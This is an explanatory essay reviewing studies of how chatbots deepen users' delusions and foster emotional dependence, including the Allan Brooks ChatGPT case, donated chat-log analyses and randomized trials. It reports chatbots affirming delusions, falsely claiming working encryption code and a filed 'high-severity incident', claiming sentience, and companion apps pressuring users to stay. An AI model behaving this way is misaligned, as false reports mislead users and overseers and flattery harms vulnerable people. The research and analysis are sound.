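A small experiment suggests self-consistency as an explanation but does not prove it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried to correct models partway through conversations with simulated delusional users. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own conduct. Each method led the model to disagree explicitly with the user, but within a few turns, once the user returned to the original theme, the model was affirming the delusion again. Models correctly criticized the same claims outside the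 conversation, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge.

Luthra's explanation is that the model keeps drawing on its earlier validating replies, and a brief correction can't outweigh them. This would fit the longer-lasting improvement in SIM-VAIL, where the researchers removed a bad reply instead of adding a correction after it. In a statistical model of real chat logs from people with delusions, the chatbots' messages also strongly influenced their own later ones. But Luthra did not test the explanation and ran most of the interventions on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. To test it properly, researchers would need to keep the user's messages fixed, edit only the chatbot's earlier replies and check whether the correction then held.

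Models do not always drift steadily toward agreement. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the claim, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Repetition alone evidently puts little pressure on a model when the claim is so easy to check. The case of the man with the number plates is different, because he brings new sightings every day and no definition settles what they mean.

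### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

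Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models had maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations. The result is meaningful because the company built a new test from realistic long conversations and selected cases that were especially likely to go wrong. But it is also narrow, since OpenAI lists it under self-harm and suicide, and the accompanying chart covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions. The result is little evidence of whether a model will still question a delusion, or keep some distance from a lonely user, after 300 messages.

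A model should discourage self-harm as well as refuse to help with it. On the 20-message histories in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm, and extra context had no clear effect on facilitating harm in general. But with extra context, GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm. A model can apparently keep refusing to help with suicide while becoming less likely to talk the person out of it, and a test that checks only for dangerous instructions would miss this change.

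### What replayed and simulated users leave out

In the three larger studies, researchers sent test messages through the interface that developers use to connect models to their own software. Ordinary users have an app, which adds instructions, safety filters and often memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They point out that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use.

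Memory is probably the most important omission for harms that develop over weeks. The man with the number plates had 60 sessions of about ten turns each. If his chatbot started every session with an empty context window, it never had more than about ten turns of history, so he could not have encountered whatever effect 350 extra messages have on a model. With memory, some of that effect might carry over, but nobody knows how much remains after the software reduces hundreds of messages to a few lines.

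Memory could also help. OpenAI found that its safety summaries, which carry warning signs into later conversations, improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A note that a user has become preoccupied with number plates might make later responses safer too, but a note that he enjoys discussing their hidden messages might make them less safe.

Simulated users let researchers expose a suicidal or psychotic character to an unsafe model, which would be unethical with a real patient. Researchers can also test the same character on nine models or on two versions of one model. The doctors who reviewed SIM-VAIL rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. Replayed histories are more realistic still, because real people wrote the messages.

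Both methods are most useful to an operator for comparing a new model version with the old one before release. The conversations would have to run much longer than ten turns, and the operator would need to keep replacing them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that a fixed set of prompts loses its value as a test once developers have trained models on it.

Neither method can measure what the replies do to a person. In a replay, the user's next message is already written, so it stays the same however good or bad the new reply is. A simulated user does react, but in the way another language model predicts such a person would, and it has no belief that could harden over six weeks. A high risk score means the judge rated the text as dangerous. Finding out whether someone like Lee would have become more convinced, lost interest or called his sister requires evidence from real people.

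## How a chatbot and a user reinforce a delusion

A real user, unlike a simulated one, can come to believe what the chatbot writes and bring that belief to the next message. Suppose the man with the number plates mentions that he saw the same three letters twice in one day. The chatbot calls this a striking coincidence and suggests that he write such sightings down. He looks for more, finds some, and feels more sure that they mean something. In his next message he describes the sightings as a pattern, and the chatbot discusses them as a pattern too.

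Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, chatbots learn to agree with users because developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like replies that agree with them. Users, in turn, prefer information that supports what they already think, and a chatbot sounds equally fluent and confident whether it is right or wrong.

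The loop is probably stronger for some people. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Isolated people may talk to a chatbot for longer, and they have fewer friends who might tell them an idea sounds odd.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The study has the usual limits of simulated users, and the researchers also told the chatbot which personality to adopt, including some that encouraged paranoia.

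### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from Ontario with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in such a loop. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did with it. He later shared the transcript with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, whose *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) notes that it is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. The New York Times also analyzed the transcript, in an article that DT Next republished in full as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so the chatbot wrote over 90% of the text they were both building on.

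The exchange began on May 6 with a children's video about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, then remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies turned from accurate to flattering. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after his first question about pi.

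Brooks had doubts from the start. That night he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "not even remotely crazy". When he said he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all. These doubts might have ended the loop, but ChatGPT reassured him each time.

The claims also grew. ChatGPT suggested using the new mathematics to break encryption. At first it wrote real programs for this, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks could not read the code well enough to notice. If the method worked, banks and governments were in danger, so on May 15, at ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him the silence showed how serious his findings were, and on May 17 it said that at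 least one security agency was probably watching him. He began to look out for a black van. By then, even evidence against the theory made him more sure of it. Adler found that ChatGPT also presented signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he could not die.

Brooks sent screenshots to friends, and several of them got excited as well. His brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which replied with a long message on why he was not having delusions of grandeur. At the time, he was spending more than ten hours a day in the conversation and barely eating.

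A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped end Brooks's delusion. He had described the theory to Gemini earlier, and it had replied that if the theory worked, he would have one of the greatest minds in history. On May 24 he asked again, framing the question as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%". He passed the two chatbots' replies back and forth for half an hour, until ChatGPT replied that the work was fiction.

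The Times attributed Gemini's answer to its receiving the whole story in one new conversation instead of piece by piece. That is probably part of the explanation, but Gemini's earlier reply suggests that the wording of the question mattered too. The newspaper also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of the conversation. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, as one would expect if earlier turns shape the next reply.

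Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself. It told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", which it had no means of doing. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a function. Brooks also complained to OpenAI directly, and its support staff at first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on the transcript, and according to Futurism they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement".

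The transcript is good evidence of the order of events because nobody had to reconstruct that order from memory. It can't show what Brooks would have come to believe with a less flattering chatbot, or no chatbot at all. He is also suing OpenAI, which is a reason to treat his later account of what he felt with some care.

### What 19 donated chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) draws on the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people account for 48% of the messages, so the totals disproportionately reflect their conversations. Researchers later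 used the same messages to build the *DelusionEval* replay test.

The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 53 behaviors, which they reduced to 28. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated from 0 to 10 how well each behavior fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. Ratings above a cutoff, usually seven, meant the behavior was counted as present. To check the results, human raters judged 20 messages for each behavior. Each share in the table is the fraction of the chatbot's or the user's own messages that showed the behavior, averaged over the 19 people. Kappa again measures the model's agreement with the human majority.

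| Behavior | Share of messages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| Chatbot gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 0.90 |
| User treated the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 0.70 |
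| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 0.40 |

The chatbots endorsed delusions in about twice the share of their messages that the users did. This doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots were leading. Their messages may have been much longer than the users', as they were in Brooks's case, and a longer message has more room for a delusional sentence.

The shares are probably also too high. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the model flagged the behavior 49 times, while a majority of the human reviewers flagged it 25 times. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary users, and a chatbot that encourages someone planning a new kitchen would score as affirming too. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and present their list as a description of these 19 people, not as a way to identify delusional conversations.

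The order of the messages fits the loop better than the totals do. The chatbots often returned users' affection when they could have explained what they were. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level.

Some of these tactics are also associated with longer conversations. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through, and counted how many messages followed each one. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as it was after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

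This result means that romantic messages and claims of sentience turn up mostly in long conversations. If one message halfway through a conversation has 200 messages after it and another has 100, the first conversation is twice as long. A declaration of love might prolong a conversation, or people might declare love only in conversations that were going to be long anyway. Moore and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their conclusion says that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, which is more than this analysis can support.

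### Measuring who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, used the logs to estimate how strongly the chatbot and the user influenced each other. They labeled each of 390,447 messages from 19 people by whether it endorsed a delusion, then modeled four paths of influence: the chatbot on the user, the user on the chatbot, and each on its own later messages.

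The model works with log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For the user's next message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here α is the user's starting tendency, z₁ is the influence that has built up from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the influence from the user's own. The two β values are the strengths of those paths. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's next message. Each z changes from one message to the next by the rule

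zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ),

where uₜ is the number of new delusional messages on that path and λ sets how fast their influence fades. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns in which half of it disappears.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
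| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The raw strength of 5.68 overstates how dominant users are. By the rule above, every influence fades once before it has any effect, and the user's influence on the chatbot fades fastest. A delusional message from the user raises the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional by 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25. The chatbot's influence on the user has a raw strength of 1.25, so a delusional message from the chatbot raises the log-odds for the user's next message by 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or about 0.53. The user's immediate influence is therefore a little over twice the chatbot's, although its raw strength is more than four times as large.

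For example, a typical participant starts a conversation with α = −2.98, which is a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion. If he endorses one and the chatbot agrees, his own message adds 0.76 to the log-odds of his next endorsement and the chatbot's adds 0.53, which raises the chance to 16%. If the same thing happens again, the new influence adds to what remains of the old. The chatbot's z is now 0.423 × (0.423 + 1) = 0.60, and its contribution rises from 0.53 to 0.75. The table continues this calculation and compares it with one in which the user says the same things but the chatbot never endorses the delusion.

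| Delusional user messages in a row | Chance that the next one is too, if the chatbot agreed each time | If the chatbot never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 34% |

Most of the rise comes from the user's own earlier messages. The chatbot also contributes substantially, but its direct influence levels off and never multiplies the user's odds by more than about 2.5, however long it keeps agreeing. Its effect on its own later replies is much larger. By these estimates, a long enough run of delusional replies would multiply the odds of another by more than fifty. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sudden increases in delusional content, while the chatbot keeps it going.

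A half-life of 2.5 turns is still short, and after ten turns only about 6% of a message's influence is left. Delusional stretches last a long time in this model because each new endorsement arrives before the old ones have faded. The model also resets every z to zero when a new conversation starts, so it leaves out whatever a person, or a chatbot with memory, carries from one session to the next. For the man with the number plates, who had 60 short sessions, this carryover may account for most of the reinforcement.

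Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influences the user at all by removing that influence from the model and fitting it again. In this one-way version, the chatbot only echoes a delusion that the user would have developed anyway. The one-way version fitted clearly worse, with a test statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, where anything above about 8 is significant at the usual 5% level.

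The test statistic is so large partly because there is so much data. Averaged over the 180,921 user messages, the two-way model gave what users actually did a probability only about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did. This small gain is a reason not to treat the test statistic as a measure of how much the chatbots mattered. It isn't an argument against the loop, because a real effect may still improve predictions only slightly.

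The test also measures only whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, not whether they cause them. If a conversation turns to secret codes, both sides will discuss them for a while, and each side's messages will predict the other's whichever side is responsible. The labels could add to this problem. The model that labeled each user message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional. And about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not, by the human majority's judgment, so the chatbot's reply may have helped prediction only by giving more evidence of what the user had meant in the message it answered.

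Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that temporal dependence is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it, and that their model treats the labels as error-free. Testing causation directly would require giving some people a chatbot that feeds delusions and others one that doesn't, which no ethics board should allow.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

"AI psychosis", the popular name for these cases, is not a clinical diagnosis. People use the term both for new delusions and for existing ones that deepen with heavy chatbot use, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* Sceptics mainly doubt that chatbots produce new delusions. Researchers at Columbia University told Columbia Magazine that they have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to developing a serious mental illness.

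The sceptics' view has some historical support, because people have long had delusions about new technology. In the 1910s, as Milton recounts, psychiatric patients in Vienna believed that others were controlling them with projectors and X-rays, and people later had similar beliefs about radio, television and the internet. Someone who was about to become psychotic in 2025 and talked to ChatGPT every day might well have had delusions about ChatGPT even if it had done nothing to cause them.

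Coincidence alone would also produce many cases. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. About one person in eight now uses ChatGPT every week, so even if using it had no connection with psychosis, roughly 100,000 of its users would develop one of these disorders each year. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling when Chandra and colleagues wrote about the problem. Even if every case were genuine, that would be far too few to reveal an increase.

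The donated logs can't show how often the loop takes hold, or whether affirmation makes the difference, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. People who told a chatbot about a strange idea and then lost interest had no reason to volunteer. A better chatbot might not have helped the users who donated logs much. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails to shift it.

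But a man who thinks the radio is talking about him can't ask it whether he is imagining things. Brooks could ask the chatbot, and it gave him the wrong answer more than 50 times. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a chatbot, unlike earlier technologies, responds at once, adapts to the person and keeps the story going.

They also ran a simulation in which both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behavior affected how delusional the user's language became. They built some simulated users from the Reddit posts of 1,166 people who wrote often about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal, and others from the posts of people who did not discuss mental health. Each simulated user talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. When the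 researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies according to how delusional the user's language had become, the increase was much smaller. This second result is experimental evidence that the chatbot's replies affect the increase, but only in simulated users.

Another reply to the sceptics is that, at least in theory, the loop doesn't require a disordered mind. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model, described earlier, has no illness and reasons perfectly from her evidence, yet a sycophantic chatbot can still make her certain of something false. To test whether the loop was responsible, the researchers compared this chatbot with one that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user thought. The random chatbot misled some users, but the sycophantic one misled significantly more at every level of sycophancy they tried, because it invented claims that matched the user's opinion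 and so reinforced it. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot was free to invent facts, half of the users became certain of the false claim.

Besides the simplifications already described, the model assumes that the user knows how likely each piece of evidence would be if either claim were true, that the pieces are independent of one another, and that all her evidence comes from the chatbot. The result comes from simulations with chosen numbers, not a general proof, although Chandra and colleagues report that the pattern did not depend much on those numbers. The least realistic assumption is that the user hears from nobody else. Brooks had a skeptical brother, wrote to dozens of experts who did not reply, and eventually consulted Gemini. Outside evidence like this probably stops the loop early for most people. The model fits best when someone has withdrawn from other people, or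 when the chatbot explains away whatever other people say.

Brooks's case is hard to classify. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The psychiatrist also considered Brooks's cannabis use significant, though Brooks says he had smoked for decades without such problems. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

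The way Brooks's belief ended may be more informative than either opinion. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change when evidence conflicts with it. Brooks gave his up within about half an hour, once Gemini contradicted ChatGPT and he could compare their arguments. That makes it less likely that he had a psychotic illness that merely happened to involve ChatGPT, and it suggests that his belief depended on ChatGPT's continued support. But this is only one case, and he had already begun to worry about the experts' silence before he went back to Gemini.

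The evidence that chatbots can deepen and prolong a delusion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can start one in a healthy person. Even if the sceptics' main claim is right, chatbots could still do serious harm, because odd beliefs are fairly common and usually come to nothing. Mehta and colleagues point out that whether such a belief is a clinical problem depends on how much it preoccupies and distresses the person and how firmly they hold it. A chatbot that moves someone from an occasional suspicion about number plates to six weeks of keeping a log has done harm, even if the suspicion was there first.

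## How emotional dependence develops over weeks and months

A person can become dependent on a chatbot without believing anything false, so even a judge with every relevant fact might find nothing to correct. Suppose a woman argues with her sister and messages a chatbot about it at midnight. The chatbot comforts her and suggests she get some sleep, which is a good reply. Three months later she messages it every night and no longer phones her sister. The latest replies may be as kind and sensible as the first. Whether they have harmed her depends on her sleep, her friendships and whether she could stop if she wanted to, and the transcript contains little information about these.

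### Attachment, dependence, problematic use and heavy use

Psychologists use "attachment" for a bond with someone or something that makes a person feel safe. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four usual signs: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough confidence from it to go about their lives. A happily married person would show all four, and none is unhealthy in itself.

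Emotional dependence is more worrying than attachment, problematic use concerns control and consequences, and heavy use is only a quantity.

| Concept | Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A bond that gives comfort and makes separation sad | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" |
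| Problematic use | Use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life | "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot" |
| Heavy use | A lot of use, whatever its effects | Minutes or messages per day |

The attachment item comes from the trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The next two come from the questionnaires used in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

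Heavy chatbot use is not necessarily problematic use. Someone who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and closes it at five o'clock may have no problem. Twenty minutes every night may well be a problem for someone who has tried to stop and hides it from her husband. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) makes a similar distinction, drawn from research on gaming and internet use. In its sample of 114 adults, how often people used AI explained only about a fifth of the variation in problematic use (a correlation of 0.44).

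The questionnaires overlap, though. The problematic-use scale asks about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, which resembles dependence, and about spending more and more time on it, which resembles heavy use. Some of the correlation between minutes and problematic use therefore arises because the scale itself asks about time spent.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. The conditions combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (anything the person liked, a set personal topic such as gratitude, or a set impersonal one such as budgeting). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

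Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from one minute to almost 28. The researchers modeled each person's emotional dependence at the end of the month, on a scale from 1 to 5, as

final score = a + b × early score + 0.10 × z + terms for condition, age and gender,

where z is the person's daily time with the chatbot, in standard deviations above or below the average. So if two people had the same early score, and one used ChatGPT one standard deviation more than the other, the model predicts that the heavier user would finish 0.10 points higher. The questionnaire averages five items, so this amounts to half a point on one of them. Heavier users also scored slightly higher on problematic use and loneliness (by 0.04 and 0.03 per standard deviation) and socialized slightly less with other people (by 0.05).

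This doesn't show that more time with ChatGPT makes people dependent, because the researchers did not randomize how long people talked. Beyond the required five minutes a day, people chose for themselves, and someone who was becoming dependent would presumably choose to talk for longer. A breakup in the second week could also have increased both usage and dependence. Adjusting for the early score helps by comparing people who were about equally dependent near the start, but it can't remove the influence of anything that happened afterwards. The early score also came from the survey at the end of the first week, so the model leaves out any dependence that formed in the first few days.

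The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly on average over the month, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

Random assignment should make comparisons between conditions more reliable. People who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than people who used text, after adjustment for minutes of use. But people also talked for longer with the voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations increase dependence, adjusting for minutes hides that part of the voice's effect.

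The trial therefore supports the modest conclusion that heavier users finished the month somewhat more dependent than lighter users with similar early scores. It doesn't show that a time limit would have protected them, or that ChatGPT made the average participant lonelier. It also provides little evidence about extreme use, which the researchers watched for but didn't see. Their heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, while Allan Brooks spent more than ten hours a day in his conversation about mathematics.

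### Making the chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, avoided part of the problem by randomizing the chatbot's behavior. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer, more talkative about its supposed experiences and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. In simulated tests, users could not easily talk the model out of the change, though they often can when the behavior comes from a written instruction.

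The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from coldest to warmest. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy, and 1,820 completed the study.

In the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions, and it grew over the month in every group, though faster with warmer models. People who had talked to a warm version also expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

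Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, since people can keep wanting a thing that pleases them less and less. Kirk and colleagues interpret their results this way. The evidence for growing sadness is a little weaker than it sounds, because most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and the question was about being sad that the conversations had finished.

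The researchers also sorted participants by how their ratings changed, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern in a month of ratings doesn't mean that 23% became dependent. It also occurred with cold versions, so the difference between the groups is a better guide to the effect of warmth. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm version than among those who talked to a cold one (one extra person in every 23). When people talked to a warm version about personal matters, the estimated difference was about 9 points (one in every 11).

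The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic in tests, so some of these effects may come from flattery. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at 0.5 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is unmodified Llama and 1 is the warmest version. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. A month later, the warmth of their chatbot made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. A developer who tested these models in single sessions would have seen the warm ones when they were most appealing and missed the change that came with repeated use. Developers often train models on preferences from short interactions like these.

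### An experiment in 2024 and its follow-up a year later

In another experiment, attachment rose but dependence apparently did not. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. They asked 89 of them to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters such as stress and relationships. The other 60 used AI as they normally would.

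Attachment scores rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The gap of 33 percentage points is very uncertain because there were so few people, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 64 points. Dependence scores rose by about 9% in one group and 10% in the other. The dependence scale covered excessive use, loss of control and withdrawal, so it was closer to problematic use than to the emotional dependence that the MIT and OpenAI team measured.

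Attachment may be harmless for most people and not lead to dependence, or dependence may develop more slowly. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the same people again in August 2025. On a dependence scale from 5 to 20, they averaged 6.01 before the experiment, 6.33 just after it and 6.87 a year later. The first increase could be chance, but the second is harder to attribute to chance.

Still, the average stayed close to the bottom of the scale, and the experiment doesn't seem to have caused the rise. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference in dependence or problematic use between people who had spent five weeks confiding in a chatbot and people who had not. Both the products and people's habits had changed a great deal by then.

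The follow-up was mainly about who develops problematic use. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use in 2025. The researchers then asked what carried this association. They estimated how strongly motivation predicted a possible link in the chain (a) and how strongly that link predicted problematic use (b), then multiplied the two:

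indirect effect = a × b.

The product was about 0.32 (0.58 × 0.55) for emotional purpose, meaning the use of AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and about 0.10 (0.33 × 0.29) for frequency. Emotional purpose accounted for 60% of the association and frequency for 18%, so purpose is a candidate warning sign. Even people with purely practical motives followed this pattern.

The chain may run the other way. Participants reported their purposes, frequency of use and problematic use in the same survey, so problematic use could equally have led people to use AI to manage their feelings. One item on the problematic-use scale is also about turning to AI to relieve anxiety, which is almost the same as using it to manage feelings, although the result held without that item. Few participants had much of a problem, with only seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of the scale and none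 averaging as high as "somewhat agree".

The evidence is mixed on whether personal conversations make people more dependent on chatbots. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than people who chose their own, and the link between time spent with the chatbot and dependence was strongest for impersonal topics. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who debated policy, and the gap widened from 7 to 10 points over four weeks.

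The comparisons differ, which may explain some of this. People can more easily rely on a chatbot for marriage advice than for arguments about tax. Discussing gratitude because a researcher assigned the topic is also different from opening the app at midnight because nothing else helps. Nobody has yet tested whether that difference matters.

### What people get out of it

Many users report real benefits. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In one survey of people who use the companion app Replika, 3% said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. We can't tell from such reports what would have happened without the chatbot, but it would be wrong to ignore them.

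One participant in the 2024 experiment wrote that ChatGPT "helped me feel smart, validated, and like a good person", and cried when saying goodbye to it. An operator who treated every sign of attachment as harm would count this person as harmed, though nothing in the account suggests that their life had got worse. The group that confided in a chatbot also became more comfortable seeking help from AI with stress, health and personal struggles, which could matter a lot to someone who has nobody else to ask.

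There is less evidence of lasting benefits. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. By the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or perceived effects on their relationships. Because only 155 people finished, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction, but it is evidence against a large one. Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, it included a comparison group that did a daily activity without a chatbot.

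Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on an 18-item measure of social health showed no corresponding pattern. The measure may have been too blunt to detect an improvement, or participants may have felt that Replika helped them when it had not.

The British trial had similar results. Warm versions improved people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and by the end the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

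### How a good reply becomes a bad habit

According to the research De Freitas reviews, each day's conversation with a chatbot relieved loneliness over a week, but the relief did not build up. Short-lived relief can still be worth having, as it is with a painkiller, but it becomes a problem if some harm keeps growing in the meantime.

The chatbot's comfort might reduce a user's contact with other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman from the start of this section would phone her sister or a friend on one bad evening in five, and that the chatbot's comfort lowers this to one in ten. On any particular evening the comfort probably doesn't prevent a call, because she most likely would not have phoned anyone. Over 60 bad evenings, though, she makes six calls instead of 12. If her friendships weaken as a result, she has fewer people to turn to on the next bad evening and more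 reason to open the app. A message that was right on the first night can therefore be part of the problem by the sixtieth. Reassurance works in much the same way in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

There is some evidence for the first step, in which a pleasing reply brings people back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side and others got one that did not. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These ratings came after a single conversation, so they don't show that people became unable to stop, as the word "dependence" in the title might suggest.

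Some companies also make their chatbots harder to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to end a conversation, for example by telling them the chatbot existed only for them. In a general sample, these tactics made people stay longer. Users may then feel guilty about abandoning the chatbot as well as sorry to lose its comfort.

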